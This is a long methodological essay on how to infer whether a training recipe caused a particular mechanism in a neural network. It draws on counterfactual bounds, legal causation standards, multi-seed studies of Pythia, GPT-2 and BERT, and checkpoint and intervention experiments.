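Tian and Pearl say that nobody can observe the joint event in PNS, a subject responding one way with the treatment and the other way without it. This is true of patients, because someone who has taken a drug can stop taking it but can't go back to never having taken it, and a patient who has died can't try the alternative. Comparing two similar patients doesn't solve the problem. Cartwright quotes Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher and critic of psychoanalysis, who thought it "utterly chimerical" to base research on two people who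 differ only in the property under study.

Networks are an exception because a developer can load the same initial weights again, and nothing from the first run carries over to the second. Two runs from one seed can therefore differ in exactly the ways that R differs from R′.

PN = 0.50 is the probability to assign to seed 17 if all one knows is that it belongs to the top row of the 100-seed table. Retraining seed 17 under R′ makes that estimate unnecessary, because the new network either contains M or doesn't. Retraining can therefore identify the individual cases that Cartwright's claims leave anonymous, at least where M depended on the recipe. It can't identify which of the other 35 seeds are cases where R produced M and R′ would have produced it by another route.

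One extra run is feasible for a small model but not for most very large ones. If rerunning seed 17 isn't feasible, the 0.50 from other seeds may still help, but it is an estimate from 70 networks, with a margin of error of roughly 0.38 to 0.62 for fresh seeds. It also averages over networks that may differ in measurable ways. Under Sober's *principle of total evidence*, the population used to judge Harry's case should reflect everything we know about Harry. Suppose half the seeds have some measurable feature in their initial weights, and the results divide as follows.

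| Seeds | M under R | M under R′ | Bounds on PN from the rates | PN from the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with the feature | 45 | 10 | 0.78 to 0.89 | 35/45 = 0.78 |
| 50 without it | 25 | 30 | 0 to 0.80 | 0/25 = 0 |
| All 100 | 70 | 40 | 0.43 to 0.86 | 35/70 = 0.50 |

M probably depended on R if seed 17 has the feature, and did not if seed 17 lacks it, so the overall figure of 0.50 is wrong for both groups. Measuring the feature also helps a researcher who has no pairs, because adding up the limits for the two groups raises the lower bound for all 70 networks from 0.43 to 0.50. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) generalizes this idea, showing how incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can rule out some possible overlaps and so tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds.

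### What the shared seed holds fixed

The estimate from a paired experiment depends on what the runs in each pair share. Suppose that whether M appears depends entirely on the order of the training data, and that each pair of runs shares its initial weights but shuffles the data separately. The two outcomes in a pair are then independent. M appears under R and not under R′ in 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of pairs, so the estimate of PN is 42/70 = 0.60. This equals the share of all R′ runs without M, so pairing the runs has added no information. A researcher who took these for true pairs would report 0.60, when sharing the data order as well might have given 0.50.

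An easy check is to run R twice with the same seed. If M appears in only one of the runs, something the seed doesn't control affects M, possibly the shuffling or tiny differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

Tian and Pearl consider whether we can assume that background conditions stay the same between the actual case and the imagined one. They think this assumption is safe for physical devices and reasonable for patients, whose genes change little, but doubtful in economics, where outside shocks are common. It fails in quantum mechanics, where the process itself is random. As with a physical device, the assumption is safe for a training run that fixes every random choice, but uncontrolled shuffling makes it doubtful, much as outside shocks do in economics.

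If R′ replaces one text source with another, the order of the new text has no counterpart in the original run and can't be held fixed, so there may be no single answer to whether M would have appeared in seed 17 under R′. Hitchcock reports that David Lewis took this view of chancy causes in general, denying that the effect either definitely would or definitely would not have occurred without the cause. One can still give a probability. If 16 of 20 runs under R′ from seed 17's initial weights lack M, each with the new text in a different order, then PN for this network is about 0.80, but the claim is about those initial weights and not about one exact run.

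Hitchcock considers a child who has a birth defect after exposure to a chemical that raises the probability of the defect, which also occurs without it. American courts assume that there is a further fact about whether the chemical caused this child's defect. There probably is such a fact if the probabilities reflect our ignorance of the details, but there may be none if they are objective chances. Probabilities across seeds reflect ignorance, since each seed has a definite outcome under each recipe. There is therefore usually a fact about whether a difference in recipe caused the outcome in a particular network.

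### "More likely than not"

Courts have long had to reason from group data to a single case. According to *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, anyone suing over a toxic substance in the United States must prove both general causation (that the exposure can cause the injury) and specific causation (that it caused the plaintiff's injury). The standard of proof is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50%.

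Many courts connect this standard with a doubled risk. The *relative risk* is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, or a/b in the notation above. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination, the court held that a relative risk above two means a better than even chance that the vaccine caused a given case. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* collects this and similar opinions. Schachtman Law also cites a 2009 federal appeals court ruling that Texas law *requires* a doubled risk as proof of causation.

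The lower bound on PN explains the number two. When a is larger than b, the bound can be written as

PN ≥ 1 − 1/(relative risk),

which exceeds 0.50 as soon as the relative risk exceeds two. As a sufficient condition, then, the rule is sound, provided that nothing confounds the comparison and the plaintiff is typical of the group. Tian and Pearl call it conservative. As a *necessary* condition it is a mistake, because a lower bound below one half doesn't show that the true value is below one half. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes the same point.

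In the 100-seed example, the relative risk is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, so a Texas court would reject the claim that R was responsible for M in seed 17. The claim would also narrowly fail the 50% standard, because the paired outcomes put PN at exactly 0.50. With a smaller overlap, however, PN could have been as high as 0.86 at the same relative risk. Among the 50 seeds with the measurable feature, the relative risk is 4.5 and the claim succeeds easily.

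Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if the courts knew PN exactly. They imagine 24 cases of leukemia over 20 years among soldiers exposed to radiation, where 18 would have been expected without it. The *excess fraction*, the share of cases that would not have occurred within the 20 years without the exposure, is 6/24 = 0.25. Two different explanations fit these numbers. The radiation may have caused leukemia in six soldiers and had no effect on anyone else. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that six cases that would have occurred after the 20 years occurred within them. Under the second explanation, the radiation harmed all 24 soldiers, so the *etiologic fraction*, the share of cases in which the exposure played some part, is 1.

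Greenland and Robins say that only the etiologic fraction should be called the "probability of causation", and the law seems to agree. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts define a cause as something without which the event would not have happened *or would have happened later*. By that definition, a machine gun causes a soldier's death even if a shell would have killed the soldier ten seconds later. If courts use the excess fraction instead of the etiologic fraction, they are biased against plaintiffs, and more data on disease rates cannot remove the bias. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, lists this substitution among the most common errors of expert witnesses and says it has entered precedents and legislation.

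PN for finished networks is an excess fraction in this sense. It counts the 35 seeds that would have ended without M, but not any in which R only made M form sooner. Estimating the etiologic fraction for patients requires strong assumptions about biology, because nobody can see when a given patient would have fallen ill without the exposure. For networks, we can see when M forms under each recipe by saving checkpoints from paired runs. Suppose M forms at least 5,000 steps earlier under R in 20 of the 35 seeds that end with M either way. The etiologic fraction is then (35 + 20)/70, or about 0.79.

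The 5,000-step threshold is a choice. Without a threshold, almost every seed would count, because nearly any change to a recipe shifts the timing a little. The measure misses seeds in which R produced M by a slow route and R′ would have produced it by a faster one.

PN also depends on training length. Greenland and Robins note that rabies used to kill everyone who developed it, yet its excess fraction for death within 120 years is zero, because all the victims would have died by then anyway. Similarly, if every seed eventually forms M under both recipes and R only makes M form sooner, PN may be high after 20,000 steps and zero after 100,000.

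## What studies of many runs support

Every bound on PN starts from two rates, which researchers must estimate by training networks and counting how many contain M. The claims this count supports depend on which runs it includes.

| Design | What it estimates | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One run of R | Whether M can form under R at all | R can yield M. |
| Many seeds of R | M's rate under R | M is common, or rare, under R. |
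| Many seeds of R and many of R′ | M's rate under each recipe | R makes M more likely than R′ does. |

Only the last design compares recipes, so only it supports the comparative reading of "R tends to produce M". Running R with more seeds can't replace a comparison with other recipes, just as dissolving more hexed salt can't replace testing unhexed salt.

The same networks can serve as different study designs, depending on the claim. The ten Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues at 410 million parameters use one recipe with different seeds, so they can't show what any part of that recipe contributed. Adding the runs at the other four sizes allows a comparison between recipes that differ mainly in model size. The full collection can therefore support a claim about the effect of size, but not about the effect of training on the Pile, because every run used it.

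### What small counts can show

If R yields M with probability p, then n runs all contain M with probability pⁿ. The usual 95% lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ equals 0.05.

| Runs with M | 95% lower bound on M's rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, the kind used above for branches, would start at 0.69 for 10 of 10. With either method, finding M in one network rules out only very low rates, and finding it in ten of ten is still compatible with a recipe that fails to produce M in a quarter of its runs.

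In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) apply the same calculation to fine-tuned language models, counting a run as a failure if it misses a required accuracy. A developer needs 22 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that a recipe fails at most one time in ten, and 459 to show with 99% confidence that it fails at most one time in a hundred. They also surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models and found that only three reported results from more than one training run, and none reported a failure rate.

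Comparing two rates takes more runs. The approximation used above for branches gives 40 runs per recipe for an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.70 from one of 0.40. A slightly more careful version, which computes the significance threshold as if the two rates were equal, gives 42, and a correction for small samples raises that to about 49. Pairing the seeds, by training each one under both recipes, helps a little. With the overlap in the 100-seed example, about 33 seeds would be enough. Comparing the rare circuit's rates from the earlier table, 0.04 and 0.01, would take more than 400 runs per recipe.

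Most studies have three to five seeds per recipe. With five seeds, the chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.70 and 0.40 is below 10%. With three, even if M appears in all the runs of R and none of the runs of R′, the one-sided p-value is exactly 0.05, because the results could be arranged in 20 equally likely ways if the recipe makes no difference. A small study that finds no difference between recipes is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

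A difference in score must be larger to count if the researcher found it by searching through many comparisons. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, estimates that when each of two recipes has one run, the difference must be at least 0.031 if the researcher fixed the comparison in advance, and 0.144 if a search turned it up.

### Outcomes that fall into two clusters

Zhao and colleagues used many more runs, training thousands of small networks to find out why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In one task, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each of many sizes, varying either the width or the number of layers.

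At many of these sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a certain size. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, except for an abrupt jump between two and three layers. A developer who trained one network per size would see either a sudden or a smooth gain in ability, depending on the seed.

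In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Among the successful runs, accuracy rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a drop in the share of runs that succeeded. A change to a training recipe can therefore improve the networks that succeed while making success less likely, which neither an average nor a single run would show.

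Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took the pretrained model Qwen2.5, randomly reinitialized its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't produce answers in the required format. With 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest did at least as well as random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10% questions.

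In a third experiment, with 80 seeds per setting, networks were trained to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. The two rules produce different questions from sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Adding other training sentences with embedded clauses made the correct rule more likely, but some seeds still learned the wrong rule even when all the added sentences had embedded clauses. Three-layer networks scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%.

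A strict pass mark can create clusters artificially, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous measures of error, and the clusters remained. They also found that the training losses of 80 seeds formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, so a developer watching only the loss couldn't tell which cluster a run was heading for.

These experiments compare many seeds of several recipes, so they support general claims, such as that using 10% questions rather than 5% makes a model of this size more likely to learn the answer format. The Qwen2.5 result applies to a narrower population than it may seem, because all the copies share one pretrained network apart from the layers that got fresh values. The 80 outcomes are therefore closer to branches from one checkpoint than to 80 independent runs, and another pretraining run might have given a different success rate.

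### From performance to mechanism

Zhao and colleagues measured what the networks could do, so a claim about M also requires knowing how success relates to M. If every network with M succeeds and no network without it does, the success rate equals the share of networks that have M. If a network can succeed without M, the two figures may be completely different, as in this invented case.

| | Successful runs | Successful through M | Successful in another way |
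|---|---|---|---|
| **100 runs of R** | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| **100 runs of R′** | 40 | 30 | 10 |

R clearly improves performance here, but it has no effect on how often a network succeeds through M.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which hidden units carried the answer, the researchers ran each network on two different sequences and copied the activity of some units from the second run into the first. If the output then followed the second sequence, those units carried the answer. The researchers defined circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time.

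The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The networks share one training recipe and differ in seed, so we can estimate how often the recipe produces each circuit size. Two-unit circuits occur in about a third of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.53. The counts can't show what in the recipe favors three units over two. The accuracy scores couldn't have revealed the variation in circuit size because they were identical.

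The obvious next step for a study like the one on question formation is to examine the internals of networks from both clusters. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues did something similar in 2025, when they trained hundreds of small models and correlated particular attention patterns with the models' behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Such a correlation makes it more reasonable to treat the share of runs that succeed as the share that develop M.

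### One GPT-2 against five others

He and colleagues also examined six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. One is OpenAI's original, and the other five share a different recipe and differ from each other only in their seeds. Those five were trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's collection, and they rescale a quantity in each attention layer. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. The original needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while each of the other five needed two.

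This comparison is only weak evidence that the difference in recipe produced the larger circuit. If the recipe makes no difference to circuit size, the model that needs three heads is equally likely to be any of the six. The chance that it would be OpenAI's is then one in six, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. No result from comparing one model with five could have given a smaller p-value.

It would take fourteen more seeds of the second recipe, all needing two heads, to bring the p-value down to 1/20, whereas one more run of OpenAI's recipe that also needed three heads would bring it to 1/21. Even then, the difference in the number of heads needed could be attributed only to the recipes' differences as a whole, because the two recipes differ in their text, in the rescaling and perhaps in other ways.

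The result also depends heavily on the 90% threshold. The best set of three heads in OpenAI's model succeeds 90.5% of the time, and the best pairs in two of the five others succeed 90.7% and 90.5%. At a threshold of either 91% or 95%, OpenAI's model needs four heads, two of the others need three, and three still need two. The five others are seeds of one recipe, so the seeds agree at 90%, where each needs two heads, but not at the higher thresholds. In the experiments with two well-separated clusters, moving the threshold between the clusters would hardly change the count.

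Circuit size may also change late in training. At the 95% threshold, the circuit in one of the five models grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. A count of networks with "a two-head circuit" therefore needs a fixed checkpoint as well as a fixed threshold.

### The answer depends on what M is

Trott's study of previous-token heads shows how much the definition of M matters even when nobody disputes the measurements. Trott ran all 36 Pythia networks on the sentences of ten English stories and calculated the share of attention each head directed to the preceding token.

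Whether a training recipe reliably produces a mechanism M depends on how M is described. If M is "a head that strongly attends to the previous token, formed early in training", the recipe produces it with almost every seed. The curves showing how the strongest such head developed had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. If M is "such a head in layer 3", the result depends on the seed. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

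The five GPT-2 models show a similar pattern. No two share the same pair of heads, but in four of the models the heads are in layers 8 and 10, and in the fifth they are in layers 8 and 9. The recipe determines the number of heads and, roughly, their layers. It doesn't determine the particular heads, which is unsurprising because their numbering is arbitrary.

Trott also compared model sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier, developed faster, and reached a higher peak of attention to the previous token. With nine seeds per size, this is decent evidence for a general claim about model size, at least within Pythia. However, Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the network's predictions, so M here is an attention pattern and may not be a working part. The study also used every checkpoint up to step 1,000 but only a few after that, so later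 changes are hard to date.

### Many recipes with few seeds

A researcher with a fixed budget can spread the runs over many recipes instead of many seeds. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) did this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, with the mechanism itself as the outcome. They generated artificial text and controlled two properties of its word pairs. *Frequency* is how often a token that was followed by another token earlier in the sequence appears again. *Reliability* is how often the same token then follows it. They trained one small model for each of 60 combinations and measured its best prefix-matching score, the attention test that Olsson and colleagues use for induction heads.

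The models with induction heads and those without lay on two sides of a fairly clean boundary, which Aoyama and colleagues describe with the formula

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

At a frequency of 0.9, a reliability of about 0.16 is enough. At a frequency of 0.01, it has to be about 0.89.

One run per combination of settings gives very little evidence about any single combination, since a result of 1 out of 1 only puts a lower bound of 0.05 on how often that result occurs. But across the 60 independently trained models, a smooth boundary separates those with induction heads from those without. This would be very unlikely if the seed mattered much, because the two groups would then be mixed together. The study therefore supports a general claim about frequency and reliability, except close to the boundary, where a different seed might have changed the result. Aoyama and colleagues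 also trained two extra seeds for six settings, and the results agreed closely, but those runs tested when induction heads form on natural text, not whether the boundary would stay in the same place.

*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) covers 25 data settings with three seeds each and uses an intervention to score which mechanism each network relies on. Averaged over all seeds, the score rises with redundancy in the training documents, from 0.479 at the lowest level to 0.962 at the second highest, then drops to 0.879 at the highest. Within a single setting, though, scores often vary widely between seeds. They differ by more than 0.3 in 13 of the 25 settings, and in eight they fall on both sides of the point that indicates neither mechanism. Rerunning a seed reproduces the run exactly, so the spread comes from the seeds, not from faulty measurement. The study therefore does not assign a mechanism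 to any one setting.

At the lowest level of redundancy, the five networks from seed 0 average 0.270, while those from the other two seeds average 0.538 and 0.630. A researcher who had used only seed 0 would have reported that low redundancy favors one mechanism, although the other seeds slightly favor the other. The general claim that redundancy shifts the balance between the mechanisms still holds, but these results don't support the claim that this setting produces a particular mechanism.

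### Deciding that two networks share a mechanism

All these counts rely on the assumption that the researcher can tell whether a network contains M. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search completely. The network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many subnetworks that reproduced its behavior perfectly, several valid interpretations of each subnetwork, and more than one algorithm that passed the standard causal tests. Two researchers could therefore examine identical networks, apply the same standards, and report different mechanisms.

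The method of analysis also matters in larger networks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies the analysis of one model on one task, using only options from published work. The resulting circuits are more alike than random circuits of the same size, but functionally they are almost uncorrelated. Conversely, circuits that look different may carry out the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. These networks consistently used the same algorithm across seeds, but their representations varied.

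*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare networks without first stating what either one does. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If networks A and B share a mechanism, A's internal representations should be about as similar to B's as to those of A's own variants. They tested this on 600 networks, each built to follow one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting-based algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting network paired with a counting network averaged 0.01. For language models on the "Mary and John" task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models and at least 0.73 within each family. The method requires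 knowing which parts don't matter, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from earlier circuit studies, so any errors in those studies carry over.

Mistakes in classification bias the rates in a predictable way. Suppose a test detects M in 90% of the networks that have it and wrongly reports M in 20% of those that don't. In the 100-seed example, the expected rates are then

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.69 under R, and

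0.9 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.48 under R′.

The difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, so detecting it takes about 85 runs per recipe, twice as many as before. An error that is the same under both recipes can keep a study from detecting a real effect, but it can't produce the appearance of an effect where there is none.

If a test for a mechanism M misses it more often under one training recipe than another, the recipes can seem to differ in how often they produce M when they don't. Researchers often develop a test on networks from one recipe and then apply it to others, where it may work less well. Suppose M occurs in half the networks under both R and R′, but the test detects 90% of its instances under R and only 60% under R′. The measured rates are then 0.45 and 0.30, and R seems to promote M when it only makes M easier to detect. Whoever classifies the networks should therefore check the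 test on known cases from both recipes, and preferably not know which recipe each network came from.

Errors in the test for M affect comparisons of paired seeds even when the error rate is the same under both recipes. If both networks from a seed have M but the test detects it only in the R network, R will seem to have made the difference for that seed, which makes the count that PN depends on wrong.

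### Explaining the recipe or explaining the network

Biderman and colleagues think interpretability should move toward studies of many runs. They say that asking why a finished model gave a certain output is useful but scientifically limited. They would instead ask why the model developed the behavior and answer with an account of the training process, because such an account applies to every model the process produces, not only to one set of weights. On this view, a claim about a particular neuron in a particular layer is at the wrong level of description, since another seed may use a different neuron. They acknowledge that comparing models across seeds has the drawback of treating whatever is specific to one seed as noise to average over.

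For a developer choosing a recipe, this is surely right, since the next run will have a new seed. But the developer has to measure the rate on their own data. In one experiment by Choi and colleagues, a procedure for fine-tuning a small model to spot made-up answers failed in none of 59 runs on question answering but in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue.

Users and auditors, by contrast, deal with one network and need to know about that one, including whatever its seed contributed. Biderman and colleagues concede that explanations of single models are useful to companies for product assurance and compliance. Trott grants that generalization wouldn't matter if interpretability were the study of individual cases, like biography, but argues that most of the field is looking for mechanisms that recur across models.

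He and colleagues show that questions about a single network can be answered directly. They audited seven publicly available chat models by intervening on them, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims about the size of a circuit, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Three of the models come from one family and recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The middle-sized one needs two heads for this, while the smaller and larger ones need three. Nobody could have inferred this difference from their accuracy. Choi and colleagues make a sensible distinction between checking a model to decide whether to deploy it and measuring a recipe's failure rate to decide whether to keep the recipe.

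An audit of this kind can show what a network contains but not why. "Why did the model develop this behavior?" can be a question about the recipe's tendencies or about one network's history, and Biderman and colleagues mostly want the first kind of answer. Rates from many runs usually don't answer the second kind of question, but sometimes they do. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B under two recipes, the second of which trained for longer at a lower learning rate. Fine-tuning failed in 21% of runs under the first recipe and 2% under the second. If those rates are exact, the probability that a failed run of the first recipe would have succeeded under the second is at least (0.21 − 0.02)/0.21, or about 0.90.

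That bound holds however one matches the runs of the two recipes. This matters because the recipes also add different numbers of new parameters to the model, so a shared seed wouldn't give them matching starting values. The conclusion is strong only because failure is so rare under the second recipe. For M in the network from seed 17, with rates of 0.70 and 0.40, the same calculation gives a bound of only 0.43.

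## What watching and altering one run supports

To learn more than rates can show about how the network from seed 17 came to contain M, a researcher has to study that network or its training run. The table lists four ways to do this, from the weakest evidence about M's origin to the strongest.

| Kind of study | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | What follows about M's origin |
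|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating | Part of the finished network | What the network can no longer do | Nothing directly |
| Tracking | Nothing | When M and related abilities appear | Events after M formed did not form it |
| Transplanting | An earlier checkpoint, which receives a component from a later one | Whether an ability appears early | The component was what the earlier network lacked |
| Altering training | Part of the recipe, from the start or from some step on | Whether and when M forms | The altered part made a difference to M |

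### Just-so stories about finished networks

Ablation doesn't alter training, but people still use it to draw conclusions about a mechanism's origins, usually by inferring a purpose. If a network does badly at a task without a particular head, they conclude that training built the head for that task. Naomi Saphra's essay in The Gradient compares such explanations to just-so stories like "How the Leopard Got His Spots". It gives the example of Europeans who believed for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honored to have a guest. Understanding that the bird is being duped requires knowing the cuckoo's evolutionary history.

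Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra points out that classifiers do better if researchers stop these neurons from developing during training. This counts against the natural assumption that a classifier develops them because it needs them. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that explains the neurons as a remnant of early training.

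Ablation can overstate or understate a mechanism's importance. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes a head that forms early and later loses its use, but removing it still does damage because it has become entangled with the rest of the network. Conversely, a mechanism may do nothing in the finished network even though the network couldn't have reached its final solution without it, much as webbing for gliding may come before wings.

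Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint shows when a part starts to matter. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes two attention heads in the smallest Pythia model that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". They began doing so just as the model got better at telling the meanings apart, but Trott points out that this timing doesn't show that the heads are involved. Disabling them had no effect early in training, before the model could do the task, but hurt its performance later. This is decent evidence about when the heads acquired their function, but not about what in the training recipe gave it to them.

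Some events in training leave no visible trace in the finished network. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training in which a model does worse than chance at choosing between two names, and worse than it does at earlier and later checkpoints. Interventions on the intermediate checkpoints show that this happens because the computation that writes the repeated name is already hurting performance while the one that later suppresses the name is still weak.

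### What a checkpoint record rules out

Saphra's remedy for just-so stories is to look at earlier checkpoints, which does rule some of them out. In the example with two data sources, checkpoints would show that source B arrived too late to have formed M. In another example, from the essay in The Gradient, Saphra's coauthors had fine-tuned text classifiers with many seeds and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that generalized differently. Some runs might have become trapped, or one cluster might just have contained slower runs that would have joined the other with more training. The finished models alone could not have separated these explanations. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did move to the better cluster.

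Even this kind of exclusion applies only to M's formation, not its persistence, and it depends on how the researcher detects M. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that internal representations become readable before they have any causal effect on the output. An event that comes too late to explain why a network contains some information could therefore still explain why the network uses it.

A more serious limitation is that the record leaves everything that came before M as a candidate cause. By the time M forms, the network has seen billions of tokens, and the architecture and objective have been in place since step zero. Because these two stay constant, timing can neither rule them out nor single one of them out as the cause.

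The fact that an ability appeared after M is equally weak evidence that M caused it. BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by predicting hidden words, develops attention heads that focus on a word's grammatical relatives, such as the object of a verb. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked this *syntactic attention* in three seeds. In each, it rose abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, and the model's grasp of difficult grammar improved sharply soon afterwards. But among 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. Saphra suggests that the seeds may have differed too little in syntactic attention for an effect to show. Or some third change in the network may have caused both jumps, as with the barometer and the storm.

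Barez and colleagues also point out that in nearly all studies that trace an ability to an earlier internal change, the researchers first analyzed the finished mechanism, then designed a measure of it and applied that measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. Such a study can still produce a just-so story, even if it dates each change. Predicting the order of events before the run would be a much harder test.

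### Moving later attention into an earlier checkpoint

If M and an ability appear at the same checkpoint, a researcher can test the connection by giving M to the network slightly early. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did this with Pythia models of five sizes and ten seeds per size. In one task, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. The ability counts as present once the correct token is the model's top prediction.

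At the two largest sizes, all ten seeds acquired the ability, while at smaller sizes some seeds never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, but seeds of the same size acquired it at very different steps. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed close to zero and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it:

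1. They gave the later network the prompt and recorded where each attention head looked.
2. They gave the earlier network the same prompt, but forced one head to look where its later version had looked. Everything else in the earlier network stayed as it was.
3. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much each one raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that had only learned to rest their attention on the first token.
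4. They transplanted the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. They found the same in three other tasks, including the "Mary and John" sentences. No single head was responsible; repeating the string, for instance, took both a head that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy.

The experiment shows that the earlier network lacked the right attention patterns. It could already use them to produce the right answer, so the parts that use the patterns must have formed before the patterns did. Tracking alone couldn't have established that order. But the result shouldn't be overstated, because the researchers chose the 16 heads for raising the same probability that the final test measures, and because attending to the right position is most of the solution in a copying task.

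The transplant doesn't show what in the training recipe produced the patterns. Both checkpoints come from the same run, so they have the same architecture, objective and seed. The only difference is that the later one has had up to 1,000 more steps of training, or about 2 billion tokens of text. Some of that text may have been especially useful, or the patterns may have been forming slowly for much longer. Transplanting them would restore the ability in either case.

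Transplanting can occasionally provide more evidence about origins if the recipient is an untrained network. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, took the output of an early layer at step 5,000, which carries information about the previous token, and fed it into the same model at its random starting point. The best prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The rise was small, but the heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training. So part of the reason these particular heads became induction heads seems to be their initial weights, which come from the seed. This matters for a claim about which heads contain M, but much less for a claim that the recipe produced M somewhere in the network.

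### Penalizing syntactic attention in BERT

To learn what part of a recipe contributed to M, someone has to change that part. Chen and colleagues provide an early example. They trained BERT with an extra term in its objective:

L(x) = L₀(x) + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here L₀ is BERT's ordinary prediction error on a text x, the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three seeds per setting. After 100,000 steps, the averages were as follows.

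| Syntactic attention | Prediction error | Score on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

With the penalty throughout, neither syntactic attention nor the grammar score rose sharply. With the reward, both rose earlier. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for the model to learn difficult grammar.

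That conclusion is about what the mechanism does, and the evidence for it is good but not overwhelming. The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 is only about twice its standard error. The penalty may also hurt grammar by discouraging the model from using related words at all, whether or not it uses them through specialized heads. Separating these possibilities requires a control, such as an equal penalty on attention between unrelated words.

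As evidence about the mechanism's *origin*, the experiment supports the claim that BERT's ordinary training recipe produces syntactic attention and the same recipe with the penalty does not. This claim is true but not very informative. The penalty targets the mechanism directly, so it would have been surprising if the mechanism had formed anyway. The result doesn't show which feature of the text or the objective makes syntactic attention useful to learn in ordinary training.

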